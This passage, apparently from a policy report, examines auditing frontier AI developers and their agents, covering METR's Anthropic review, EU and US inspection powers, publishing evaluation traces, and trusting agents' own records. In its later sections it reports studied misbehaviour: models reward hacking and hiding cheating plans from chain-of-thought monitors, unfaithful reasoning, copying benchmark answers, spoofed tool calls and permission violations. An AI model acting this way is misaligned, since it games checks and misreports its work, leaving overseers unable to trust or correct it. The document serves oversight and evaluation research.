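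METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative but left the main conclusions in place.

### Too few auditors and too many logs

METR took part in all three cases, so they are stronger evidence about METR than about auditors in general. Deep audits also take a lot of skilled work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's effort at Anthropic equalled about two and a half full-time people. Over 11 weeks, that is roughly 27 person-weeks for one question at one company.

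That is a lot for a small nonprofit but not for an industry. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes two more kinds of assessment. One would cover a company's internal incidents and whether training may hide signs of worse behaviour. The other would cover whether internal agents could get away with serious harm. If each took as much work as the first kind, doing all three at the four companies in the spring exercise would need about seven people for a year. Paying for that is feasible, but few people have both the necessary skills and the companies' trust.

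Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with specialist qualifications, and want auditing organisations to work together when no single one has all the expertise needed. They also want independent checks on the quality of audits, since rapid growth could bring in many auditors who do only superficial checks. Another remedy is to reserve the deepest access for a few questions. Anthropic is setting up three levels of outside assessment, and so far only METR is at the highest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Groups at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews.

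Companies also have to give auditors scarce staff time. The two Anthropic employees who worked most closely with METR met with it often, collected data and did analysis for it. METR believes they know more about measuring the speed-up than anyone else at the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison to reduce this burden, but a liaison can't replace the researchers who understand the data.

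More auditors wouldn't fully solve the problem of volume, because an agent can write records much faster than a person can read them. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt acknowledged after the August inquiry that there are not yet good ways to understand what many agents are doing together. But limiting access wouldn't help, because the company's own staff would have to summarise the same logs and would probably also use AI to do it.

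Auditors can check the AI's reading. Suppose an AI agent sorts the 70,000 messages and files and marks nearly all of them as unimportant. People then recheck a random 300 of those and find no mistakes. By the rule of three, the agent has probably missed something important in no more than 1% of them, but that could still be about 700 messages and files. The check would support a broad statement about what most agents were doing, but an auditor who relied on AI to read the logs shouldn't claim that no agent did a particular thing.

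### Findings that readers can't check

Deep access can require readers to trust the auditor's account instead of the developer's. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgment about Anthropic far more than would be ideal. The problem is worse because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same files.

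Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, increasing the risk that METR was studying. The second reason is a strong one for keeping methods out of a public report, but not for withholding them from another trusted auditor.

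McCandlish also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is useful because he knows the evidence, but it isn't independent confirmation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Some investors might welcome the news that its models are improving twice as fast.

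METR's report shows readers where the gaps are by including a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Brundage and colleagues would let companies and auditors publish a shortened version and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. For an ambiguous question like the speed-up, a second team with the same access would help most. If both teams independently estimated a speed-up of about two, readers would have a much better reason to believe the figure, even though they couldn't see the data.

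### Whether deeper access changes the answer

None of these cases had a second team with less access working on the same question, so nobody knows what such a team would have concluded. The closest thing to a comparison is Anthropic's August risk report, which METR read in both its public and private versions.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

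The public wording hid how close the estimate was to two, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold set by Anthropic. So the deeper evidence did not change the overall verdict on risk, but it affected a question that could decide when the company has to act. This is a single example, and METR had other internal data when it judged the public version.

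METR's understanding of what might slow Anthropic's progress also changed several times as it received more detailed information. By the end, it had seen no evidence of an obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this. An auditor who had stopped halfway might have reported something different. This is evidence that access matters, though it also suggests that even more information could have changed METR's view again.

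Auditors can find some faults without deep access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. But one of its main criticisms was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A careful outsider could have noticed this by reading the published argument.

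A proper comparison would be fairly easy to design. A company could plant known faults, such as leaving one team's test agents out of its monitoring, and ask three groups of auditors to look for them. The first group would get the company's summary, the second would also get selected internal records, and the third would have access close to that of an employee. The company would count the faults each group found, its false alarms and the hours it worked. If the second group found nearly as many faults as the third, companies could keep their most sensitive material closed without weakening the audit much.

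## The case for inspection by public authorities and for publication

METR's deepest audit depended on Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic decided which data and interview topics to leave out. A company with more to hide could have refused the audit altogether. One way to take this choice away from developers is to give public authorities a legal right to inspect them. Another is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they safely can, so that anyone can check it.

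### Inspecting companies that would refuse an audit

Suppose five companies use agents internally and one of them monitors its agents badly. If audits are voluntary, that company has the strongest reason to refuse. If it does, auditors visit only the other four, and their reports make the industry look safer than it is. A public authority with a right of inspection can examine the fifth company too. It can also ask all five the same questions and compare their answers, which METR tried to avoid doing in its spring report. The authority can also punish a company that lies.

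In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, points to METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. An inspector with legal powers could have demanded the missing information, whereas METR could only report the gap.

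### What the European Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A general-purpose model is one that many different products can use, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The powers also apply to Meta, which has not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice.

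Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the technical documentation that a provider must keep, along with "any additional information" it needs to check compliance. If this information isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for instance after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

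Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. Access may include:

- the model's weights and source code
- the computers that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators interact with the model
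- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

Access must suit the evaluation's purpose, and the Commission must specify the technical means and the deadline. The company must not impose limits that would materially impede the work, so the Commission could probably demand a version of the model without its usual filters. Uuk wanted the regulation to state this explicitly, but the final text does not.

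The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity. Otherwise, the company could see which tests they ran and adapt the model to them.

Neither the regulation nor these two articles mention agent traces or chains of thought. An inspector who runs an agent herself can make her own traces, and with access to the system's state she could probably read the raw reasoning. Her right to traces that the company already holds, such as those from agents used by its staff, is less clear. "Any additional information" could include them if the Commission needed them, for example, to check whether the company had properly documented a serious incident. This is an inference from the wording, and a company could challenge it in court.

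Companies that send documents to the Commission electronically must add a qualified electronic signature, as defined in EU law. Unlike an unsigned ECP report, a signed document shows who submitted it and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the content is true. But under Article 101, a company that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or fails to give access to its model, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

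Article 93 also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. These measures require initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

The Commission began by sending information requests about safety and security to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, in late August, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In October it was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. A request doesn't mean that a company broke the law. The requests don't involve access to models, so they give little indication of how the Commission will use its stronger powers.

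### What American laws require

Outsiders have weaker rights in the United States. California and New York require large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Such laws rely mostly on the developers' own documents, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) was signed in July 2026. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance annually, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require such audits. Outside audits remain voluntary there until the duty begins in January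 2028.

The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on the auditor's access and on the retention and publication of audit results. It doesn't specifically mention agent traces, but a developer's framework must cover the risks of using its own models internally. If the developer commits in the framework to monitoring internal agents, the auditor would need some traces or monitoring records to check that it does. A compliance audit is weak when the framework is vague, because the auditor has little to check.

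Illinois officials also get information directly from developers. Large developers must send regular summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Developers must also report a critical safety incident to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise safety concerns and gives them confidential channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These protections matter because an employee may know about a record that the company left out of the file it gave the auditor.

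California passed two further laws in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for designating independent verification organisations, which would assess the safety of models and the safeguards around them, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A bank could use the register to find an auditor for its agent, but being listed doesn't give an auditor the right to see a developer's records.

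The White House Accord, which six AI companies signed in September, is voluntary, so its promise of an independent auditor or evaluator gives no outsider a right of access. The FRONTIER Act is not yet law, so it gives no one that right either.

| Rule | Who may see what | Are agent traces covered? | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission and its experts may see documents, the model and its weights, up to employee-level access | Not by name; inspectors can make their own and may be able to demand existing ones | A fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
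| Illinois SB 315 | From 2028, a yearly auditor sees what the law's access rules allow; officials get risk summaries and incident reports | Probably where the auditor needs them to check compliance | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Assessors who meet state standards may examine models and safeguards | Not singled out | Apparently nothing, because the laws mainly set standards for assessors |
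| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator sees what the company agrees to show | Only if the company agrees | No legal penalty |

The penalties differ enormously for large companies. A developer with $20 billion in revenue risks at most 0.005% of that revenue for a first violation in Illinois, compared with 3% in the EU. If the developer considers its traces very valuable, it might rather pay the Illinois penalty than show them, although it would also have to explain the violation to its customers.

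### Whether a public authority can do the work

A right of inspection is of little use to a public authority that lacks the staff to exercise it. The EU unit that assesses the most advanced models had 36 staff around the time its powers began, according to 72news.ru's *Евросоюз ужесточил контроль за безопасностью искусственного интеллекта*, a summary of a Politico report. If each person works 45 weeks a year, the unit has about 1,600 person-weeks. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took roughly 27 person-weeks. A study of that size at each of 30 companies would use half the unit's year and would cover only one question about each company.

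At four companies, the same study would take about 7% of the year. This supports the advice Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI gave Soares, to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. The Commission can also bring in outside experts, and it has a scientific panel of 60, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports. But panel members aren't full-time inspectors, and Uuk, who favours strong powers, accepts that there are still very few qualified evaluators. For the next few years, the EU will probably have to choose between inspecting a few companies in depth and inspecting many superficially.

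Companies also worry about their secrets. The EU's appointed experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security, but the implementing regulation creates a less obvious way for secrets to leak. When the Commission prepares to fine a company, it must normally let that company's outside lawyers and technical experts read the whole file, including documents from other companies. If the firm behind the bank's agent complained about the AI laboratory and submitted traces as evidence, the laboratory's outside experts could read them.

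These experts must not share the documents with the laboratory. For three years after the investigation, they must also tell the Commission if they go to work for the laboratory or a competitor. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold or redact a document whose disclosure would do too much harm. The rules depend on people keeping their word, as the confidentiality agreements in private audits do. An official inspector's login is no harder to steal than a private auditor's, so official inspections also need the technical protections that developers use for auditors.

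Fears that inspections will slow releases are harder to justify. A developer doesn't need an inspector's approval to release a general-purpose model in the EU, and Illinois requires one audit a year, not one per release. An inspection takes staff time, but the launch can go ahead unless the Commission orders interim measures. However, the public may have used a faulty version for months before an inspector looks at it. An authority could check risky models before release, but developers would then have to wait, and 36 people could easily become the bottleneck.

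### Duties of a company that builds on a bought model

Most of these rules don't apply to the firm that makes the bank's agent, because it rents its model. The firm doesn't develop frontier models, so the Illinois law doesn't cover it however much it earns. In the EU, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply to the AI laboratory. The Brussels Times reports that national authorities supervise most agents that other companies build on such models.

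Such a firm still has some duties in the EU. Since August 2026 its agent has had to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI. The firm also has some rights against the laboratory. According to Arab 48, the laboratory must inform companies that build on its model about what the model can and can't do. If the firm suspects the laboratory is breaking the rules, it can report this to the Commission through a dedicated channel.

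Whether the EU AI Act requires companies to keep an AI agent's logs depends on what the agent does. Articles 12, 19 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. A high-risk system must automatically record events that help people spot risks and monitor how it works. The company that provides the system and the company that uses it must each keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. Article 21 requires the provider to give an authority access to its logs if the authority makes a reasoned request.

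The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The rules will require event logs, which may not include every message or the chain of thought. An agent that only answers questions and files payment disputes is probably not high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require the firm to keep its traces. If the bank later let the agent decide who gets a loan, the logging rules would apply.

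Other laws can fill part of this gap. In the US, Regulation E requires banks to keep evidence of compliance for at least two years, though it doesn't mention agent traces. If the agent gave a customer a required notice only in the conversation, the bank's other records may not show it, and the trace is the best evidence that the bank complied. The bank is responsible for keeping this evidence, so its contract with the software firm should give it the traces.

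### Publication by default

The public doesn't necessarily learn the results of an official inspection. In April, Uuk asked the Commission to commit to publishing a summary of each evaluation, with legitimate trade secrets removed. The final regulation doesn't require such summaries. A bank deciding whether to switch to a new model might never learn that the Commission had found a serious fault in it.

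Canada's AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should start from openness and justify each exception. Its paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, appeared on the website of the Canadian government's innovation department. The institute wants every evaluator to publish at least:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to
- the method, including how the graders work
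- the version of the model or system, and its settings
- the uncertainty and known limits of the results
- the evaluator's ties to the developer

The institute would keep three kinds of material out of public reports: dangerous information, such as questions about making weapons; methods for getting past a model's safeguards; and test questions that developers could use as training data. Evaluators can still share withheld material privately. An evaluator who finds a way past a model's safeguards could send the details to the developer and to a trusted government body, and publish only a general description. If she can't publish a weapons test, she can still explain how she built and checked it and give a few harmless made-up examples.

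Unlike a private audit, publication doesn't require the evaluator to guess what every reader needs. A bank may care about one legally required notice, while a researcher wants to know whether the LLM judge is biased toward long answers. Other people can also find mistakes the evaluator missed, such as the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which a list of scores would not have revealed.

The institute is advising evaluators, not proposing a duty for developers, and it doesn't specifically call for publishing traces. But a rule of openness with justified exceptions would favour publishing any trace that contains nothing sensitive.

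### What readers can check with traces

The Canadian paper gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87% isn't clearly better. The results for each question give a reader more evidence, because the same two scores can come from different patterns of answers. If the models differ on just four questions and the second model wins all four, a split that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight. If they differ on 24 questions and the second model wins 14, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than half the time.

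With full traces, a reader can also check how the agent got its results. Suppose the shop reports that its refund agent passed 94% of 200 runs. Unlike the score, the traces would show whether the agent looked up each order before paying, whether the 12 failures all came from customers who lied about the price, and whether the LLM judge passed a reply that misled someone.

Traces can also show that a test measured the wrong thing. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, published a guide to automated tests. The guide, *Best Practice*, describes models that searched for the answers online, disabled failing tests or found solution files someone had left behind. A model may also behave differently if it notices it is being tested, or do badly because the service that runs it is faulty. The network recommends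 reading transcripts, especially those of failed or unusual runs, to find such problems.

The network considers average scores alone insufficient. It wants evaluators to keep full logs of the tested model and any LLM judge, along with the exact version and settings. Evaluators should also label each log as coming from a trial run or the final test, and record which settings they tried and rejected. With these records, a reader could tell whether the refund agent passed on its first attempt or its third.

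However, the guide only recommends that evaluators keep these logs, not that they publish them. This helps inspectors at least as much as the public, since inspectors can't examine deleted logs. The guide also doesn't cover tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

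Readers of published traces still have to trust whoever selected the records, as readers of an ECP report do. To rule out missing or invented records, they have to test the agent themselves.

### Legal protection for independent researchers

Testing someone else's agent can be legally risky. Suppose a researcher poses as a customer of a bank to check whether its agent gives the required notice as reliably in Spanish as in English. She may be breaking the bank's terms of use, and the bank could close her account or threaten to sue. A safe harbour is a promise, in law or from the company, that researchers who follow agreed rules won't face these consequences.

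Researchers and lawyers called for such protection at an October 2024 workshop, described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections for software researchers cover security testing, and that the law should also explicitly cover tests for problems such as discrimination or harmful answers. The test in Spanish would need this broader protection because the researcher is looking for unequal treatment, not a way to break in.

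Geiger also said it would help make the case to have real examples of research that legal fears had prevented. This suggests that advocates had few documented examples at the time, so it is hard to tell how much useful research a safe harbour would add. The argument for one is still strong, because a company can easily make its own promise and can exclude harmful conduct such as taking other customers' data.

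A researcher who finds a fault also needs to know whom to tell. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, pointed out at the workshop that software security has settled rules for this and AI doesn't. If the fault lies in a rented model, it may affect every company that builds on that model. The researcher testing the bank's agent might have to warn the bank, the software firm and the AI laboratory, and might find that none of them considers the fault its responsibility.

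### When publication spoils the test

A trace includes the task and often the answer, so publishing traces can leak the test into the training data of later models. Evaluators sometimes add a distinctive string of text to published tests so they can detect copies in training data. The Canadian institute doubts this is enough and recommends withholding a large share of the questions, though experts still disagree about how large.

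An evaluator can also use the withheld part to check whether the published part has leaked. Suppose an evaluator publishes 50 of 500 tasks, chosen at random, and keeps the other 450 private. If a later model passes 90% of the public tasks and 70% of the private ones, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, because a model that passes 70% of such tasks would pass 45 or more of the 50 less than one time in 1,000. The evaluator can then rely on the private result. The institute thinks impartial outside bodies are well placed to keep such tests.

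Companies can reduce the loss further by publishing tests, with their traces, when they retire them. The shop has to replace its held-out scenarios from time to time anyway. Readers would get the evidence a few months late, but they could check whether the shop's earlier claims had been accurate.

Publishing test traces needn't delay a release, since a company can do it afterwards. It also exposes fewer people than publishing records of real conversations, because the customers in a simulated bank, for example, are invented. A competitor could still learn how the company writes its prompts and designs its tools. That is a reason to remove the prompts from the published version, but usually not the customer's request, the tool calls or the reply, because readers need those to check whether the agent followed the rules.

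## Whether an agent's own account of its actions can count as evidence

Inspectors, auditors and readers of published traces can all reach the wrong conclusion if the records are misleading. Suppose the shop's refund agent reports that it looked up order 4417 and refunded $18 for a broken mug. Anyone checking this has three sources: the agent's own account, the surrounding software's records, and the changes in the shop's systems.

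The agent's own account includes its reply, its explanation for evaluators and its chain of thought. The model writes all of this, so if a shop's agent writes "I checked the order", that shows only that the model produced those words. The surrounding software can record each tool call and its result independently of what the model writes. But it misses actions that don't pass through it, and an agent may be able to alter a log in its own workspace. The shop's systems show the outcome, such as an $18 payment to the customer's card, but they may not show whether the agent looked up the price or relied on what the customer said.

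ECP's `evaluation_context` field is part of the agent's own account. The agent's side also supplies the `tool_calls` field, although that field looks like a software record. `tool_calls` counts as independent evidence only if the code that fills it in captures the calls as they happen and the agent can't change that code.

### Corrections and checks that the trace doesn't show

Even an honest agent can give a misleading account. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong number in about 15% of calls. The prompt told the agents to use the calculator but didn't warn them that it could be wrong. The experiment covered eight models, with up to 1,000 runs each.

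In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 in its next step without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and its final answer was right. Depending on the model, 10% to 85% of the faults whose effect the researchers could trace ended in a silent correction like this.

An ECP report would not show such a correction, because it lists tool calls but not what the tools returned. A reader who saw a calculator call and a right answer would assume that the number came from the calculator. This does no harm in arithmetic, but a refund agent that ignored the price in the order system because another price seemed more plausible would leave the same kind of record.

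Agents may also mention checks that don't appear in the log. In a smaller set of 30 problems, Opus 4.8 repeated a calculator call in two runs. In three other runs, its text contained a phrase such as "double-check", but it didn't repeat a call. These were not necessarily false claims, since it may have redone the sum without the tool, but an auditor can't confirm them from the log.

Automatic labels add another source of error. The program in this experiment recorded a check whenever an agent repeated an identical call, so it missed silent corrections and counted some agents stuck in a loop as careful. When people reviewed the labels, those for checking were the least reliable, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A report that an agent "verified its results in 90% of runs" therefore means little unless it explains what the program counted as verification.

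The agents also checked less when they couldn't work out the answer themselves. Several models rechecked the calculator on arithmetic problems, but none did so on a second task, which required retrieving the energies of molecules. Similarly, a refund agent can't know from general knowledge what a customer ordered, so tests on easy arithmetic could overstate how often it would question a wrong record.

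### How far to trust a chain of thought

A model writes its chain of thought while working on the task, so the chain of thought is usually better evidence than an explanation prepared for evaluators. But it can still leave out what determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may have different rates.

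With a disclosure rate of 25%, a chain of thought that doesn't mention a forbidden hint is weak evidence that the agent didn't use it. If an agent uses the hint in half of its runs, the omission lowers the probability that it did so in a given run only from 50% to about 43%. An explicit plan to cheat is much stronger evidence, because a model rarely has a reason to write one if it is doing the task properly.

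Reading an agent's reasoning can therefore be very useful, even though the reasoning is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to pass programming tests without doing the work. They report that a second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it could see only the actions.

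The same study shows how developers can destroy this evidence. During training, a model gets a reward for good results and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. If a training grader also reads the chain of thought and lowers the reward for any plan to cheat it finds there, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing the plan down, and the grader can't tell these apart. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model in the study kept cheating and stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

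If a firm rewards a model for explanations that evaluators like, the model may learn only to write convincing ones. An engineer who edits the prompt until an LLM judge accepts the agent's explanations creates a milder version of this problem. An auditor who relies on a chain of thought should therefore ask whether any grader that affected training could read it, and should ask the same about `evaluation_context`.

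The evidence may also get weaker as models change. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought. The company had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. An auditor of Astra can't assume that a monitor would catch 95% of cheating just because one did on an older model.

### When a score can't be read without the trace

The third source, the environment, can also mislead, because a successful result doesn't show how the agent got it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

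How testers count cheated runs can determine whether a model reaches the 50% success rate that defines the time horizon. In an invented example, a model tries ten long tasks, solves four honestly, fails three, and gets the right result on the other three by cheating. Its success rate is 40% if the cheated runs count as failures, 57% if the testers leave them out, and 70% if they count as successes. Without the traces, nobody could tell which three runs were in dispute.

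An agent can cheat without deliberately attacking the test. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score supports a claim about an ability only if an agent needs that ability to succeed. Searching the web is ordinary behaviour, but it spoils a test of scientific reasoning if the agent finds the paper that contains the answer.

Their method, HackDetect, examines finished runs. It starts with the test's rules, the trace, the submitted work and the record of the score. A filter picks out events that might matter, and an LLM judge then considers three questions about each one:

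- Did the test make a shortcut available?
- Did the agent use it?
- Did the result earn credit that it shouldn't have?

Software then checks that the events and files the judge cited exist. HackDetect counts a run as misleading if a faulty grader gave full marks to an empty submission, but not if the agent opened a hidden answer file and didn't use it.

Shao and colleagues applied HackDetect to 2,385 runs from 15 tests. On the Frontier Science problem set, it flagged 331 of 494 successful runs (67%), mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. In a human-labelled subset, runs that closely matched the source scored 0.85 on average, while the others averaged 0.40. In the five cases that allowed a fair comparison, shortcuts raised the score by 0.45 to 1.00.

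The problem was much less common on most other tests. On five internal test sets, HackDetect flagged 3 of 981 runs. Three of the researchers work for Tencent, so an outside check of the internal sets would be useful.

HackDetect makes mistakes too. On 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labelled, it found 29 of the 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. About 94% of its flags were right, partly because copying was common in the sample. If only one run in ten involved copying, only about a third of its flags would be right at the same error rates. An auditor should use the flags to decide which traces to read, and not treat them as findings.

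Network records can show attempts that don't appear in an agent's finished work. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, tested agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Even if a proof is valid, the agent might have copied it. In one evaluation, agents made 425 requests to public code-hosting sites across 26 of the 86 audited tasks, and the software refused them all. Nobody knows whether any of the requests would have led to a solution, and some may have been harmless attempts to get ordinary software. In earlier tests with weaker restrictions, however, Lwin found submitted proofs that were almost identical to the reference solutions, and traces showing how the agents had reached those solutions.

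Lwin's logs also showed that agents had not caused some of the failures that an auditor with only the scores would have blamed on them. Login errors had produced 229 records of failure without any paid use of the model. In another batch, the software recorded five failed proofs without ever calling the model, and all five succeeded when Lwin ran them properly.

### Records that the agent can't alter

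A trace assembled from an agent's own messages can contain invented events. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in found faked tool calls ("tool-call spoofing") in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Someone who needs to know what an agent did should therefore get the record from the tools or from software between the agent and the tools.

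Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test framework, HarnessAudit, on this principle. A tester writes a specification for each task, which the framework uses to set up mock services for the agents and hidden rules for judging them. While the agents work, the framework logs every tool call, data access and message between agents. It also saves the state of the environment before and after the run. It loads the hidden rules only at the end, so the agents can't tailor their behaviour or accounts to the rules.

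Liu and colleagues tested ten combinations of model and harness on 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance and healthcare. In the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks and 0.34 for staying within its permissions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 and 0.77. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would have chosen the agent that broke more rules.

Gemini also had the highest overall score, 0.41, which combines completion, permissions, valid steps and stability under disturbances. (The paper's text gives the best score as 0.32, but 0.41 is in its results table and follows from its formula.)

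Agents usually chose a suitable tool but used it on the wrong data. The refund agent would make this mistake if it looked up another customer's order. A list of tool names would look normal, so the log also has to include which record the agent opened.

HarnessAudit uses code to check permissions, but GPT-5.4, one of the models under test, judges some of the other results. A more important limit is that the testers control the mock services and can log everything in them. The shop can't log everything in the systems of its payment provider or an outside delivery firm, and would have to ask them for their records.

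Software can also record calls in a working product. Aegis, for example, intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or asks a person. In tests described by Nian and colleagues, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It typically added 8.3 milliseconds to each call, so delay is a weak reason not to keep such records. Even if real attacks resembled these 48, Aegis could still miss up to about 6% of them, by the rule of three.

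Nian and colleagues rank records by how hard they are to alter unnoticed. The weakest records have no protection. At the next level, the system prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. Above that, fingerprints link the entries in a chain. At the top, a digital signature also lets an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it. Aegis reaches this level.

Many agents have more basic problems. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source projects that found 617 security weaknesses, 64% of which involved tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. Three members of the team helped build the scanner, which looked for weaknesses in code, not gaps in logs. The findings still matter for evidence because an attacker who can run commands through an agent's tools may also be able to change its logs.

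### What a signature adds

Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software vendor JFrog, want to tie an agent's records to the work it produced. They deal mainly with agents that write code. The usual record of a code commit shows what changed and who submitted it, but not which model wrote the change, what instructions the model had or which tools it used.

Under the proposal, software attached to the harness would log each agent session, including prompts, chain of thought, tool calls and results. It would store the logs where the agent can't reach them. When someone commits the code, the software would sign a statement that links the commit to the fingerprint of every session log and names the person responsible.

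Before deployment, a gate would check the signature, confirm that the statement refers to this commit, and recompute the fingerprints. It would block the release if the statement was missing or a log didn't match its fingerprint. The code-hosting service GitHub treats a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied, so the gate has to report a failure explicitly when a record is missing.

Such a signature would reveal later edits to an ECP report. But as Kainan and Hershman acknowledge, it can't show that the claims in the record are true or that the record includes every session. If the refund agent writes that it looked up the order when it didn't, the signature only preserves the false statement. An auditor should therefore check that the logging software is trustworthy before relying on its signature.

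For customer-service agents, the proposal would let a company leave out session logs that contain another firm's secrets. An auditor might then have a signed summary but no logs to check it against. Kainan and Hershman describe the components but don't report them in operation, so there is no evidence yet on how often the gate would block good releases or let bad ones through.

### Testing the programs that check the evidence

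A complete log can still lead to a wrong verdict if the checker misreads it. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which the facts change while the agent is working. For example, a clinic's location may change after the agent reads it but before the agent books an appointment. The booking may then be wrong even though the agent correctly reported what it had read.

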